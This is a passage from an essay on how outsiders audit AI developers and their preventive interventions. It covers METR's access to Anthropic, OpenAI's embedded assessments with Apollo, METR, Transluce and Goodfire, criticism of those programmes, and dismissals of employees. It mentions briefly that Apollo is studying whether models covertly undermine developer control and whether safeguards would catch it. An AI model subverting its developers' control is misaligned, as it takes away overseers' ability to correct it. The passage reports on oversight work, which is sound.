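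The proposal would still help an auditor in two ways. First, a forecaster with no stake in the outcome has one less reason to distort no-action forecasts. Second, the predictor can list the intermediate statements behind a forecast, with a probability for each, and the auditor could compare some of these with what police find. If the system predicted that the man had explosives, was angry at the railway company and would act within the month, a search could test the first statement and interviews could test the second, but nobody could test the third after an arrest.

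### Outside access to AI developers in late 2026

Outsiders have gained much better access to AI companies during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved.

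Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing a guardian's software likewise wouldn't reveal whether staff ignore alerts at weekends.

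On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers near-employee access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

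OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| Organisation | Arrangement at OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control |
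| METR | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Goodfire | Work on site during training runs | Debugging and alignment |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Critics think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read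 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Access to employees matters because they might reveal what a log's keeper left out. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, an auditor would lose information whatever the reason for the dismissals.

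These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The White House accord that OpenAI cites as a reason for its programme encourages companies to work with an independent auditor, but the accord is voluntary. Funding for evaluators is also unsettled, and an evaluator that gets money or access from the company it scores risks losing it by scoring harshly.

None of the reviewers has announced that it will study whether preventive actions were needed. Apollo comes closest, because OpenAI will give it records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. But Apollo will use them to study whether models subvert control and whether the safeguards would detect it, so it is looking mainly for missed threats. METR's mandate at Anthropic covers the company's safety practices in general and may include needless interventions, though the published terms don't mention them.

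The outside organisations do part of the scorer's work, while the companies still forecast, decide and keep the records. OpenAI could reasonably go further with its referrals to the police by letting an assessor review a random sample of referrals and near-referrals. The assessor would also need a copy of the log from before each referral, so that OpenAI couldn't leave out awkward cases.
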